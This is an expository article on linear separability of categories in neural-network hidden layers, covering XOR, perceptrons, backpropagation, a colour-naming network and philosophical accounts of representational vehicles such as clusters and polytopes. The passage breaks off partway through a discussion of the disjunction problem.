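# Linear separability of hidden-layer categories and correct classification in neural networks

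## Hidden layers, activation space and linear separability

Two sets of points are linearly separable when a flat boundary can divide them without error. In two dimensions the boundary is a straight line, and in three it is a plane. An artificial neural network that sorts inputs into categories turns each input into a list of numbers before producing an answer, and that list is a point in a space. In a network that classifies well, flat boundaries can usually divide the points of different categories. Many people have taken this separability to be the reason the network classifies correctly. Others explain correct classification by the clusters that the points form, the regions that the network's output weights define, or the arrangement of the points as a whole.

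### Units, layers and activations

A network of this kind consists of many small computing elements, called units, arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the raw input (the brightness of a pixel, say) or from units in an earlier layer. It multiplies each number by a weight specific to that connection, adds the products, and then adds a bias, which is the same for every input. With two inputs, the sum is z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. The bias determines how easily the unit turns on. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, treat it as a threshold with the sign reversed. A unit with a bias of −1.5, for example, needs more than 1.5 from its inputs before its sum is positive.

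The unit then passes z through a fixed function f, and the result, f(z), is its activation. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* covers three popular choices. The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. All three functions are nonlinear. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

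Input units hold the data, and output units hold the answer. There is typically one output unit for each category, and the answer is the category whose unit has the highest value. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Rumelhart and his co-authors define hidden units as those whose states the task does not specify. The training data may record that a picture shows a cat, but they don't specify how the forty-first unit of the second layer should respond to it, so the training procedure has to determine that.

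Suppose a hidden layer has two units and some input gives them activations of 0.9 and 0.2. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point on a plane with one axis for each unit. Similarly, a layer of 500 units gives a point with 500 coordinates. The layer's activation space is the space that has one axis per unit, and each input corresponds to one point in it. Distances, midpoints and the two sides of a boundary keep their ordinary definitions in this space, even when it has too many dimensions to picture.

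The readout consists of the network's own weights from the last hidden layer to the output units. It assigns every point in activation space to a category, and the points it assigns to a category form that category's decision region. Unless some connections skip the hidden layer, the readout receives only the point's coordinates, so information about the input that those coordinates don't preserve can't affect the classification.

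### Two definitions of linear separability

Let h be a point in activation space, w a list of weights with one entry per axis, and w·h the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For a constant b, the points where w·h + b = 0 form a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space around it. w·h + b is positive on one side of the hyperplane and negative on the other. Two sets of points are linearly separable if some choice of w and b makes w·h + b positive for every point in one set and negative for every point in the other.

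A unit also computes the sum w·h + b before it applies f. So saying that two categories are linearly separable in a layer means that one further unit, with the right weights, could tell them apart. It does not mean that the network contains a unit with those weights or similar ones.

Equivalently, two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all weighted averages of them; in the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins at those points. If the sets are separable, some expression w·h + b is positive on one set and negative on the other. Its value at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its values at those points, so it is positive throughout the first hull and negative throughout the second, and the hulls cannot share a point. Conversely, if the hulls do not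 meet, the sets are separated by the hyperplane halfway between the two hulls' closest points, at right angles to the line joining them.

Hulls are most useful for proving that separation is impossible, since one point that lies in both hulls is enough to prove it. Neither definition requires the points of a category to lie close together. Two long, thin streaks of points, side by side, are linearly separable even if each point's nearest neighbour belongs to the other streak.

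### Exclusive-or

The standard example of two categories that no hyperplane divides is exclusive-or, or XOR. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The four possible input pairs are the corners of a square. (0,0) and (1,1) belong to category 0, while (0,1) and (1,0) belong to category 1.

One category contains (0,0) and (1,1), and the other contains (0,1) and (1,0). Both pairs have the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), so that point lies in both convex hulls and no line separates the categories. If a single linear unit could separate them, its sum at that point would have to be both negative, as the average of two negative values, and positive, as the average of two positive values.

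The textbook chapter *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation* derives the same result algebraically. If a unit turns on only when the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds a threshold θ, XOR requires four conditions, one for each corner: 0 < θ, w1 > θ, w2 > θ, and w1 + w2 < θ. Adding the second and third gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. Because θ is positive, w1 + w2 must also exceed θ, which contradicts the fourth. Of the sixteen possible labelings of the corners with 0s and 1s, a single unit can produce all, including AND and OR, except XOR and its reverse.

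Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, describe the obstacle as one of similarity. A network without hidden units gives similar outputs to similar inputs, and XOR demands the same output for the inputs that have least in common. The remedy is to change which inputs count as similar, and a hidden layer of two ReLU units is enough to do it:

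h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

| Input (x1, x2) | Hidden point (h1, h2) | h1 − 2·h2 | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The line h1 − 2·h2 = 0.5 separates the categories in activation space. An output unit with weights 1 and −2 and a bias of −0.5 has a positive sum for the two mixed inputs and a negative sum for the other two.

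Both hidden units first add the inputs, so (0,1) and (1,0) land on the same point and later layers cannot tell them apart. This alone does not make the categories linearly separable. Without the ReLU, the inputs would land on (0,−1), (1,0) and (2,1), which lie on one straight line with the category-1 point in the middle, so no hyperplane could separate that point from the other two. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, which moves the first point off the line. The three points then form a triangle, and a straight line can separate any corner of a triangle from the other two.

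*Multilayer Perceptrons*, an online textbook chapter that works through this solution, concludes that the hidden layer "bent the space" so that a linear unit could classify the points, rather than classifying them itself. This describes the arithmetic correctly. The chapter also contrasts discovering a representation with memorizing the four points, but the example cannot support this contrast. The four points are the only possible inputs, so there is no new input on which a representation and a memorized list would give different results. Cinar and Gaussier's course slides, *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce a more modest reading from the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. On that reading, the hidden features in the XOR example only let the model fit its training set, while learned features in more realistic applications can also help with new cases.

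### Perceptrons and the learning of hidden layers

The question of linear separability predates trainable hidden layers. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a pattern-recognising device. As Minsky and Papert (1969) define it in *Perceptrons*, it applies a fixed set of simple yes-or-no tests to a figure, multiplies each result by a weight, and outputs 1 if the sum of these products exceeds a threshold. Only the weights and the threshold can change.

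The learning rule changes the weights and threshold only when the output is wrong. If the output comes on when it should stay off, the rule raises the threshold by 1 and lowers by 1 the weight of every input that was on. If the output stays off when it should come on, the rule does the opposite. The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that this procedure finds weights that classify every example correctly, provided that such weights exist. They exist exactly when the categories are linearly separable in the space of the test results.

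A theorem in Minsky and Papert's book shows that a perceptron whose tests each cover only a small patch of the picture cannot determine whether a figure is connected, that is, all in one piece. The proof has the same structure as XOR. It starts with a long disconnected figure. A certain change at its left end makes it connected, and so does a certain change at its right end, but both changes together leave it disconnected. No test is wide enough to cover both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the perceptron's total whether or not the other has been made. To classify the figures correctly, either amount alone must lift the total over the threshold. Both together then lift it even higher, so the perceptron wrongly accepts the last figure as connected.

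XOR is also the smallest case of Minsky and Papert's parity theorem, which concerns telling whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. The course chapter *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis* states the theorem in terms of a perceptron's order, the largest number of inputs that any one of its tests uses. Parity on n inputs requires order n, so at least one test must use all n inputs.

Rumelhart and colleagues (1985) credit Minsky and Papert with observing that enough hidden units can always recode the inputs so that any required mapping becomes possible. XOR needs only one hidden unit if the inputs also connect directly to the output. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on, and it then contributes −2 to an output unit whose threshold is 0.5. The hidden unit adds a third axis and lifts the corner (1,1) off the plane of the other three, so that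 a plane can separate the categories. On these four inputs, this is equivalent to the ReLU solution, where h1 is the sum of the inputs and h2 is 1 only when both are on.

In 1969 nobody had a general rule for finding such units by training. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgment" that the extension to several layers was "sterile" the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That judgment was a guess about future research, and multilayer networks later showed it was wrong, but Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold.

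The difficulty was one of credit. The right answer for an output unit is on record, so its error is easy to compute, but a hidden unit has no right answer of its own. Backpropagation gets round this by replacing the on-off threshold, which has no usable slope, with a smooth function such as the sigmoid. It then becomes possible to calculate how a small change in any weight would alter the error at the output. For an output unit the error signal is δ = (target − output) × f′(z), where f′ is the slope of f. For a hidden unit j it is

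δ_j = f′(z_j) × Σ_i w_ij·δ_i

where i runs over the units that j feeds and w_ij is the weight from j to i. Each hidden unit thus receives a share of the error of every unit it influences, in proportion to the connecting weight. The procedure changes each weight by a small amount, proportional to the error signal at the receiving end times the activation at the sending end, and repeats. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made the method widely known in 1986, though David Parker and Yann Le Cun had found variants independently and its mathematical core goes back to Seppo Linnainmaa's thesis of 1970.

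Back-propagation learned XOR in all but two of hundreds of runs. Both failures occurred in networks with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. In one such network, the inputs (0,1) and (1,1), which belong to different categories, each turned on both hidden units, whose contributions cancelled at the output and left it at 0.5 for both inputs. Networks with larger hidden layers learned faster. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, found that the average number of presentations needed fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with thirty-two.

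The networks did not always find the solutions a person would draw. One XOR network ended up with a hidden unit that comes on when neither input is on. In a network that learned parity on four inputs, the number of hidden units switched on, out of four, matched the number of 0s in the input, regardless of their positions. Its sixteen inputs therefore produce just five patterns of hidden activity. In the 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues describe a network that detects whether a string of six binary digits is symmetrical about its middle. Its two hidden units have equal and opposite weights, set so that mirror-image digits cancel. All eight symmetrical strings land on one point, with both units off, while any other string turns on one unit or the other. The asymmetrical strings spread out along two arms that meet at this point, so a single line can separate them from the symmetrical strings.

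These networks answer correctly, and a hyperplane can separate the categories in the space of their hidden-unit activations. It is natural to infer that they answer correctly *because* of this separation, but the inference needs care. A linear output unit can answer correctly only if a hyperplane separates the categories in the space it works on, so the separation may only restate the success in geometrical terms rather than explain it.

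The same 1986 paper also describes a network that learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, such as who is whose aunt. Its output had one unit for each person. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it also got the other four right. Its hidden units had come to encode nationality, generation and branch of the family, none of which the input or output codes made explicit, and the paper attributes the success on the four new facts to these features. Knowing only that a hyperplane could separate each correct answer from the rest would not reveal them. This leaves open whether dividing the space in this way explains why a network classifies correctly, and how much the division tells us about the layer in which it appears.

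## The view that separable regions explain correct classification

Philosophers of connectionism, which models thinking with neural networks, have a standard account of why a network classifies correctly. O'Brien and Opie (2005) call it the conventional story in *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?*, where they describe it before criticising it. On this account, a network computes by turning a pattern of activity across its input units into a pattern across its output units. The input pattern might represent the light that a surface reflects, and the output pattern the name of its colour. The output is right because training has divided the hidden layer's activation space into linearly separable regions that match the distinctions the task requires. O'Brien and Opie say it is "widely agreed" that feedforward networks, in which activity passes only from input towards output, owe their correct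 answers to this division.

O'Brien and Opie cite several works for the general story but none for that last claim, so the phrase reflects their own impression of opinion in philosophy. Townsend (2023) gives much the same account in the thesis *Representation in Neural Networks*, saying that the hidden points of a trained network group together in a way that suits the task and makes correct output easier. This support is not fully independent, since O'Brien and Opie supervised the thesis.

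### The colour network

The standard example is a network that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell built to name colours. Its input is a reflectance spectrum, which records how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. The network has 61 input units, one for each reading taken every 5 nanometres from 400 to 700 nanometres. It has three hidden units and five output units, one each for red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The correct output for a red spectrum is 1 on the red unit and 0 on the other four. The spectra come from a University of Kuopio database of measurements of colour cards from the *Munsell Book of Color*, a standard set used in tests of colour perception.

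O'Brien and Opie give the number of spectra as 523 and the network's accuracy as better than 90%. Their figure of 523 matches the number of training spectra in Laakso and Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998). Laakso and Cottrell started with 627 spectra and set aside every sixth one, 104 in all, to decide when to stop training. They ran two experiments. In the first, they thinned each spectrum to 12 readings and gave every network three hidden units. In the second, they used all 61 readings and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. The network in O'Brien and Opie's example has the design of the second experiment.

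A network with three hidden units has a three-dimensional activation space, which can be drawn. O'Brien and Opie trained a series of these networks on the same data and plotted their hidden-layer activations. In every network, the colours occupied distinct parts of the space, and planes could separate them cleanly.

When Laakso and Cottrell grouped the raw input spectra by distance, greens were mixed with other colours. When they applied the same method to the hidden layers of their trained networks, the colours were grouped roughly as people group them. This fits the conventional view well, since the hidden layer appears to sort the colours in a way that makes them easy for the output units to classify. But grouping by distance doesn't test for linear separability, since a plane can divide two categories whose points are close neighbours. The mixing therefore doesn't show that the colours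 were inseparable in the 61-dimensional input space.

A comparison of weights also supports this view. O'Brien and Opie trained 20 networks to nearly 100% accuracy on the colour task and correlated the weights between the input and hidden layers for all 190 pairs of networks. The correlations scattered around zero. If networks with such different weights all name colours correctly, it is reasonable to look for what their hidden layers have in common, and separable colour regions are an obvious candidate. But the comparison may exaggerate the differences. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so the first unit in one network may do the same job as the third in another, and a correlation between whole sets of weights would miss the match.

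### What correct classification entails

An argument that does not depend on experiments also supports the view. If a linear readout labels every point correctly, the categories must be linearly separable in the last hidden layer, and the readout's weights define the hyperplanes that separate them.

For each category k, the readout computes a score from the hidden point h:

s_k(h) = w_k·h + b_k

The network's answer is the category with the highest score. Suppose that every answer is correct and that there are no ties. At every red point, the score for red is then higher than the score for blue. Subtracting one score from the other gives

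(w_red − w_blue)·h + (b_red − b_blue) > 0

At every blue point the same expression is negative. By definition, the red and blue points are therefore linearly separable, with weights w_red − w_blue and constant b_red − b_blue. The argument works for any two categories, so a readout for five colours contains ten such boundaries. Passing the scores through a sigmoid or turning them into probabilities in the usual way makes no difference, because neither step changes which score is highest.

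If a network names every colour correctly through a linear readout, planes must divide the colours, so O'Brien and Opie's plots could hardly have shown anything else. The plots illustrate the theorem but aren't separate evidence that separability causes success. If a network is 90% accurate, the proof covers only the spectra it labels correctly. The rest lie on the wrong side of at least one of the readout's boundaries, though a different set of planes might still divide all the colours without error.

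The proof also assumes that the readout receives input only from the last hidden layer. The XOR network with direct connections from the inputs to the readout violates this assumption. Its one hidden unit is off for both (0,0) and (0,1), which belong to different categories, but the network classifies both correctly.

A critic could object that separability cannot explain correct classification because it follows automatically from it. Defenders of the view have a good reply, which is that a linear readout can only divide the space with flat boundaries, so any rearranging the task needs must happen before the readout. That rearranging is complete exactly when the categories are linearly separable. Separability also helps to explain failures, such as that of the XOR network whose hidden units responded alike to (0,1) and (1,1), which belong to different categories. Better output weights would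 have helped little, because the fault was in the hidden layer.

### Pairwise and one-versus-rest separability

With more than two categories, "linearly separable" can mean two things. Categories are pairwise separable if, for any two of them, some hyperplane divides one from the other. They are one-versus-rest separable if, for each category, a single hyperplane divides it from all the others at once. A hyperplane that divides a category from all the others also divides it from each one, so one-versus-rest separability implies pairwise separability. Pairwise separability does not imply one-versus-rest separability, as an example in one dimension shows.

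Suppose a hidden layer has one unit, with activation h, and categories A, B and C each have a single point, at h = −1, 0 and 1 respectively. Let the scores be −2h − 1 for A, 0 for B and 2h − 1 for C.

| Hidden point h | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | A |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | B |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 | C |

Choosing the highest score gives the right answer every time. A cut at −0.5 separates A from B, a cut at 0.5 separates B from C, and a cut at 0 separates A from C. But no single cut puts B on one side and both A and C on the other, because B's point is the midpoint between the other two and so lies in their convex hull.

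The kind of separability a network needs depends on how it gives its answer. If it picks the category with the highest score, the categories must be pairwise separable. If each category has its own output unit with a threshold, and that unit must be on for its category and off for the others, the categories must be one-versus-rest separable. The colour network has one output unit per colour, and O'Brien and Opie describe these units as binary. On that description, a fully correct network needs five planes, each with one colour on its positive side and the other four on its negative side.

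This requirement partly explains a result of Laakso and Cottrell, who found that networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. With one hidden unit, all the points lie on a line, and a single cut can isolate only a category at one end. At most two of the five output units could then respond correctly to every spectrum. With two hidden units, the points lie in a plane, and the five categories could sit at the corners of a pentagon, where a straight line can cut off any one corner. The need for separability therefore doesn't explain why two units were too few. The reason may be that two units could not arrange these particular spectra this way, or that training did not find the weights.

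Some networks have no output unit for an individual category. Townsend describes a face-recognition network by Cottrell and a colleague that the philosopher Paul Churchland used as an example. It has 4,096 inputs, one for each point in a 64-by-64 picture, 256 hidden units and eight output units. One output unit indicates whether the picture shows a face, two indicate gender, and the other five together give a binary number that names the person. Each of those five units gives one digit, and divides the people who have a 1 for that digit from the people who have a 0. Any two people have different numbers, so at least one unit's hyperplane must divide them if the network names both correctly, but no single hyperplane has to separate one person from everybody else.

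The same method works for A, B and C. One thresholded unit turns on above −0.5 and another above 0.5, so the codes are 00 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C. The two cuts together identify B, which no single cut can isolate.

Pairwise separability is slightly too weak to guarantee that a highest-score readout exists. Boundaries drawn separately for each pair can be independent of one another, but a readout's boundaries all come from the same scores, so the difference between the scores for A and C always equals the A–B difference plus the B–C difference. For example, three long streaks of points arranged like the blades of a pinwheel can be separable pair by pair even when no three linear scores label every point correctly. A claim that a layer's categories are "linearly separable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of separation.

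### Separable categories with the wrong readout

Separability is necessary for correct classification but not sufficient. In the ReLU network for XOR, if the output unit's bias alone is changed from −0.5 to −1.5, the unit's sum becomes −1.5 for both category-0 points and −0.5 for the category-1 point. Since these sums are all negative, the network outputs 0 for every input and misclassifies two of the four. The hidden points have not moved, so the same line still separates the two categories.

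If the original output weights and bias all change sign, the boundary stays in the right place but the labels on its two sides are swapped. The network then gets all four inputs wrong, even though the categories are still linearly separable in the hidden layer.

If two categories are linearly separable in the last hidden layer, some linear readout would classify every point correctly, but the network's own readout may not do so. Separability in that layer is therefore necessary but not sufficient for perfect classification by a linear readout.

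The gap matters less in practice than the example suggests, because backpropagation trains the output weights along with the rest, so they are not arbitrary. If the categories are separable but the readout is still wrong, retraining the output unit alone with the hidden layer frozen can correct it. The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that the perceptron rule would find weights that work. If the categories are inseparable, retraining the output unit cannot remove every error. A separability test can therefore show whether changing the readout alone could eliminate a network's errors on a set of examples.

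Correct outputs don't show whether the categories were separable in earlier layers or at which layer they first became separable, so researchers have to measure this. The XOR inputs are not linearly separable, but a correct network makes them separable one layer later. A later layer can also destroy a separation that existed before it. If two categories have points at −1 and −2, a cut at −1.5 divides them, but a ReLU unit that receives these numbers maps both to 0. Correct outputs show only that no such loss was permanent.

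### The source of the hidden points

O'Brien and Opie object to the conventional view on different grounds. They point out that the weights between the input and hidden layers determine both the hidden activity for any given spectrum and the overall layout of the activation space. The hidden patterns are "the products, not the source, of processing", so what they represent cannot have guided the process that produced them. O'Brien and Opie conclude that an account of how networks compute must find representations in the weights, and look for a structural resemblance between the weights and the task.

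The objection is correct about the step from the input to the hidden layer. A plane dividing the red points from the blue ones does not explain how the network maps a red spectrum to a point among the red ones. But classification also includes a step from the hidden layer to the output, where the position of the hidden point determines the answer. O'Brien and Opie acknowledge in a footnote that the relations among hidden patterns affect what happens downstream. They also write that the colour network succeeds because its activation space is divided into regions for the colours. Their criticism shows that the conventional explanation is incomplete, but it does not refute the part about the step from the hidden layer to the output.

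The gap in this explanation matters most for new inputs. According to Townsend, the face network classified all its training pictures correctly and identified 98% of new photographs of the eleven people it had been trained on. It always recognized pictures of strangers as faces, but classified their gender correctly only about 80% of the time. An accurate geometrical description of these errors is that about a fifth of the strangers fell on the wrong side of a boundary already fixed by training. Explaining why most fell on the right side requires knowing which features of a face the hidden units respond to, and the existence of the boundary does not show this.

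### Reading regions as categories

Holders of the view usually also conclude that an investigator can find out what categories a network has by finding the regions into which its hidden space is divided. The readout gives the same label to every input whose hidden point falls in a given region, so the region for red is a natural candidate for the network's own category of red. On this reading, an input counts as red for the network when its hidden point falls inside that region.

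The region a hidden point falls in can be a better guide to how a network classifies it than its distance from other points. *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* describes a network with 300 hidden units that Bullinaria trained to read English aloud, using 2,998 one-syllable words, until it pronounced all of them correctly. Its output weights selected different regions of the hidden space for different sounds. When Bullinaria grouped the hidden points by distance, irregular words were grouped with regular words of similar spelling, such as "pint" with "tint" and "give" with "gibe". Someone relying on these groups would expect the network to mispronounce "pint", but it pronounced the word correctly. The output weights compute weighted sums, not distances between points, so a boundary can pass between two neighbours.

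The same study shows the danger of relying on a boundary an investigator draws. Bullinaria used discriminant analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction along which labelled groups are furthest apart relative to their spread. The groups were words with the long vowel of "pint" and words with the short vowel of "tint". On 160 points the method separated the two groups perfectly, but it did equally well when Bullinaria assigned the points to groups at random. With all 511 relevant training points, the true groups separated much better than random ones, but the resulting direction still misclassified new words that the network pronounced correctly. Even when Bullinaria used 14,766 made-up words and non-words to define the direction more accurately, the two groups overlapped heavily along it.

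Bullinaria's remedy was to project the hidden points onto the network's own output weights. The proof that correct classification entails separability supports this choice, since the hyperplanes it uses are the readout's. Those hyperplanes determine how the network classifies any point, including those outside the training set. A hyperplane that an investigator fits afterwards may divide the training points in the same way but classify the points between them differently. The investigator would need further evidence that the network uses that division before calling the regions on either side the network's categories.

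## The views that clusters or decision regions carry the content

If a network has a category of red, something inside it must stand for red. Philosophers call whatever does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. A dot on a map is a vehicle, and the town it marks is its content. In a hidden layer, candidates for the vehicle include a single unit, the activation pattern that one input produces, and a region of activation space. Regions are the conventional choice, but that choice leaves their boundaries undetermined, because many different hyperplanes can separate the same points.

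Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, calls for an explicit choice of vehicle and proposes clusters, which are groups of activation points that lie close together and far from other points. Azhar (2014), in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, proposes polytopes, which are regions whose flat boundaries are set by the output weights rather than by where the points lie.

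### Shea's requirements for a vehicle

A network's connections, weights and activation function determine its response to every input. In the doctoral thesis *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, which contains an earlier version of the cluster account, Shea (2003) grants that a description of these features is complete but finds it too specific to explain the network's success. Networks that learn the same task can have very different weights, as O'Brien and Opie's comparison suggested. Shea rejects the sceptical view that such networks share only their success and that each simply has enough spare capacity to fit its training examples. Trained networks often respond correctly to inputs outside the training set, which Shea argues would be mysterious if they had only fitted the examples.

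He therefore sets four requirements. As Townsend reports them from the 2007 article, an explanation of how a network represents should:

- capture a property of the mechanism by which the network performs its task
- leave out the details of particular weights and activation patterns
- be able to apply to different networks that learned the same task
- help to explain the network's correct answers on new samples

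Linear separability explains correct classification better than a list of weights, which describes the mechanism of only one network, or the statement that a network "has learned the colours", which is true of every successful network but describes no mechanism. It is less successful at explaining how networks classify new samples, because a hyperplane that separates the training points may fail on others.

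Many investigators have instead treated each hidden unit as a vehicle and looked for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. Shea objects that the shared property is often a long list of alternatives joined by "or", and that adding or removing one unit changes the content of every pattern in the layer. He also denies that every unit has to represent something. His later paper, *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, uses Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks as an example. One version encoded each of the 12 light readings as an eight-digit binary number, which took 96 input units. A single digit has no meaning without the other seven. The readings 127 and 128, for instance, are for almost the same amount of light, but their codes, 01111111 and 10000000, differ in every digit.

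### Clusters as vehicles

To find the clusters in a layer, an investigator runs the trained network on many samples, keeps the ones it classifies correctly, and plots their hidden points. Points count as close if the distance between them is small relative to the region all the points occupy. Shea reports that after training the points often fall into fairly distinct clusters, and he takes each cluster to be a vehicle.

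He accepts that there are various ways to find clusters and that their boundaries may be vague. The number of clusters can also be vague. For example, the points 0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and 10 on a line form two clusters if a gap of 2 is too small to separate clusters, and three if it is large enough. This makes it unclear how many things the layer represents, whereas a vague boundary affects only the points near it.

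Shea's main example is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn English text into speech sounds. They paired samples with their closest neighbours in the hidden space, then joined each pair to the nearest other pair, and continued until they had a tree. The tree's broadest division was between vowels and consonants, with finer divisions by type of sound. Because the procedure uses only distances, this match with vowels and consonants must come from the layout of the hidden points. The tree alone doesn't prove that the points form distinct clusters, since the procedure produces a tree for any set of points, even evenly spread ones.

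The network was trained to get individual sounds right, and it picked up the broader division while learning to do this. A cluster can thus represent a property that is not one of the network's output categories. This matters for Shea's account because clusters can then explain something that a list of correct outputs would leave out.

On Shea's account, two networks share a cluster if the same set of inputs activates a cluster in each. One network may have three hidden units and the other fifty, and their weights may be entirely different. If the same red spectra cluster together in both hidden layers, both networks have a cluster with the content red. Their other clusters need not match, so the red cluster would have the same content even if only one of the networks separated green from blue. An investigator can therefore compare networks one category at a time.

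### How clusters explain correct answers on new inputs

Suppose a colour network receives a spectrum that differs from every spectrum in its training set and may not even be linearly separable from spectra of other colours in the input space. If the spectrum's hidden point falls in the red cluster, the later weights perform nearly the same calculation on it as on the red training spectra, and the network gives the same answer.

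For Shea, the mechanism explains why the network answers "red" again, but explaining why that answer is correct requires the cluster's content. This content is a task-relevant property that the training spectra share, and "red" is correct only if the new spectrum has it too.

Shea's account does not explain how the earlier weights put the point in the cluster, so O'Brien and Opie's objection to the conventional view also applies to it. But it makes the testable prediction that a network should do better on new inputs that land inside a cluster than on those that land between clusters. Separability alone gives no reason to expect this, since a point can lie far from every cluster and still be on the correct side of the boundary.

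Shea also distinguishes representing something from carrying information about it. A unit carries information about a property if its activity changes the probability that the property is present. Before training, every hidden unit carries such information about many properties at once. NETtalk's hidden layer had no relevant clusters before training, and Shea holds that by forming these clusters, training turned mere information into representation. According to Townsend, Shea specifies in the 2007 article what content to ascribe to a cluster but does not try to explain what gives the cluster that content.

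### Polytopes and mutual information

Azhar's vehicles have exact edges. Townsend explains them with a network that has two hidden units and one output unit, whose activation is

y = tanh(w1·h1 + w2·h2 + b)

An output above one threshold indicates class 1, and an output below another indicates class 2. If w1 = 2, w2 = 3, b = 0.3 and both thresholds are 0, the boundary is the line 2·h1 + 3·h2 + 0.3 = 0. The hidden point (0.2, −0.1) gives a sum of 0.4, so it lies in the class-1 polytope, however far it is from any other point. If the thresholds are instead 0.5 and −0.5, two parallel lines divide the plane into three polytopes. The same point gives an output of about 0.38, so it falls in the middle strip, which indicates neither class.

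Several output units cut the space into more pieces. The colour network's five planes can cut its three-dimensional activation space into as many as 26 polytopes. At most five of those would turn on exactly one colour unit. The rest would turn on several or none. (ReLU hidden units also divide a network's spaces into polytopes, but Azhar's come from the readout.)

To assign content to a polytope, Azhar uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two things are the class of an input and the polytope its hidden point lands in. Each pairing of a class x with a polytope y contributes

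P(x, y) × log2 [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

P(x, y) is the share of all inputs that belong to class x and land in polytope y. If class and polytope were unrelated, this share would equal P(x) × P(y), and the pair would contribute 0 to the mutual information, which is the sum of all the pairs' contributions. A polytope's content is that an input of class x has occurred, where x is the class with the largest contribution for that polytope.

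In an example with ten inputs, five from each class, all the class-1 inputs land in polytope 1. Four of the class-2 inputs land in polytope 2, but the fifth lands on the wrong side, in polytope 1.

| Polytope | Input class | Number of inputs | P(x, y) | P(x) × P(y) | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.158 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
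| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.400 |

The total is 0.610 bits, and perfect sorting would have given 1 bit. The contribution of −0.158 is negative because fewer class-2 inputs land in polytope 1 than expected by chance. The content of each polytope is the class that makes the largest contribution for it, which is class 1 for polytope 1 and class 2 for polytope 2.

The stray input shows how a polytope can misrepresent. Its hidden point lies in polytope 1, whose content is that a class-1 input has occurred, but the input belongs to another class. The network's wrong answer follows from this false representation. Townsend reports that Azhar applied the method to three sets of networks, and that the method assigned contents both where the polytopes separated the classes neatly and where some points fell on the wrong side.

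The rule can assign a polytope a class that is not the most common one in it. Suppose that 90 of 100 inputs belong to class 1 and 10 to class 2, and that a polytope contains nine inputs from class 1 and eight from class 2. Class-2 inputs make up 10% of the whole set but 47% of this polytope. Class 2 contributes about 0.179 bits and class 1 about −0.069, so the content is class 2. The polytope therefore misrepresents nine of its seventeen inputs, but it can still indicate class 2, just as a smoke alarm that goes off mostly for burnt toast still indicates fire.

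On this account, content also depends on the network's own readout, as the two faulty readouts for XOR show. With the bias of −1.5, all four inputs share one polytope, so every contribution is 0 and the polytope has no content. With the signs reversed, each category still has its own polytope, so on Azhar's rule the hidden layer represents every input correctly, and the error is in the labels that the output unit assigns to the polytopes.

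### The disjunction problem

The stray input also raises the disjunction problem, an old difficulty for theories that derive content from correlation. If a vehicle represents whatever reliably activates it, the content of polytope 1 should be "class 1 or the stray", because hidden points land there when the input belongs to class 1 or is the stray. The stray would then no longer be an error, and the same reasoning could turn any mistake into a correct representation of a longer list of alternatives. A disjunction is a statement whose parts are joined by "or", which gives the problem its name.

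A symbol for horses may also respond to cows seen in the dark. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory, which Shea describes in his paper on representational development, the symbol still means horse if its response to the cows depends on its response to horses, but not the other way round. Applying this theory to polytope 1 would require knowing whether the stray would still land there if class-1 inputs did not, whereas Azhar's rule needs only the probabilities.

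Azhar claims a new solution that depends on the precise way his framework combines causes with information. The ten inputs allow a check on how much of the work the largest-contribution rule can do. "Class 1 or class 2" covers every input, so it contributes 0 bits and loses to class 1. A narrower disjunction does better. The five class-1 inputs and the stray form a group of six, all of which land in polytope 1, and the group contributes

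0.6 × log2 [ 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.6) ] ≈ 0.442 bits

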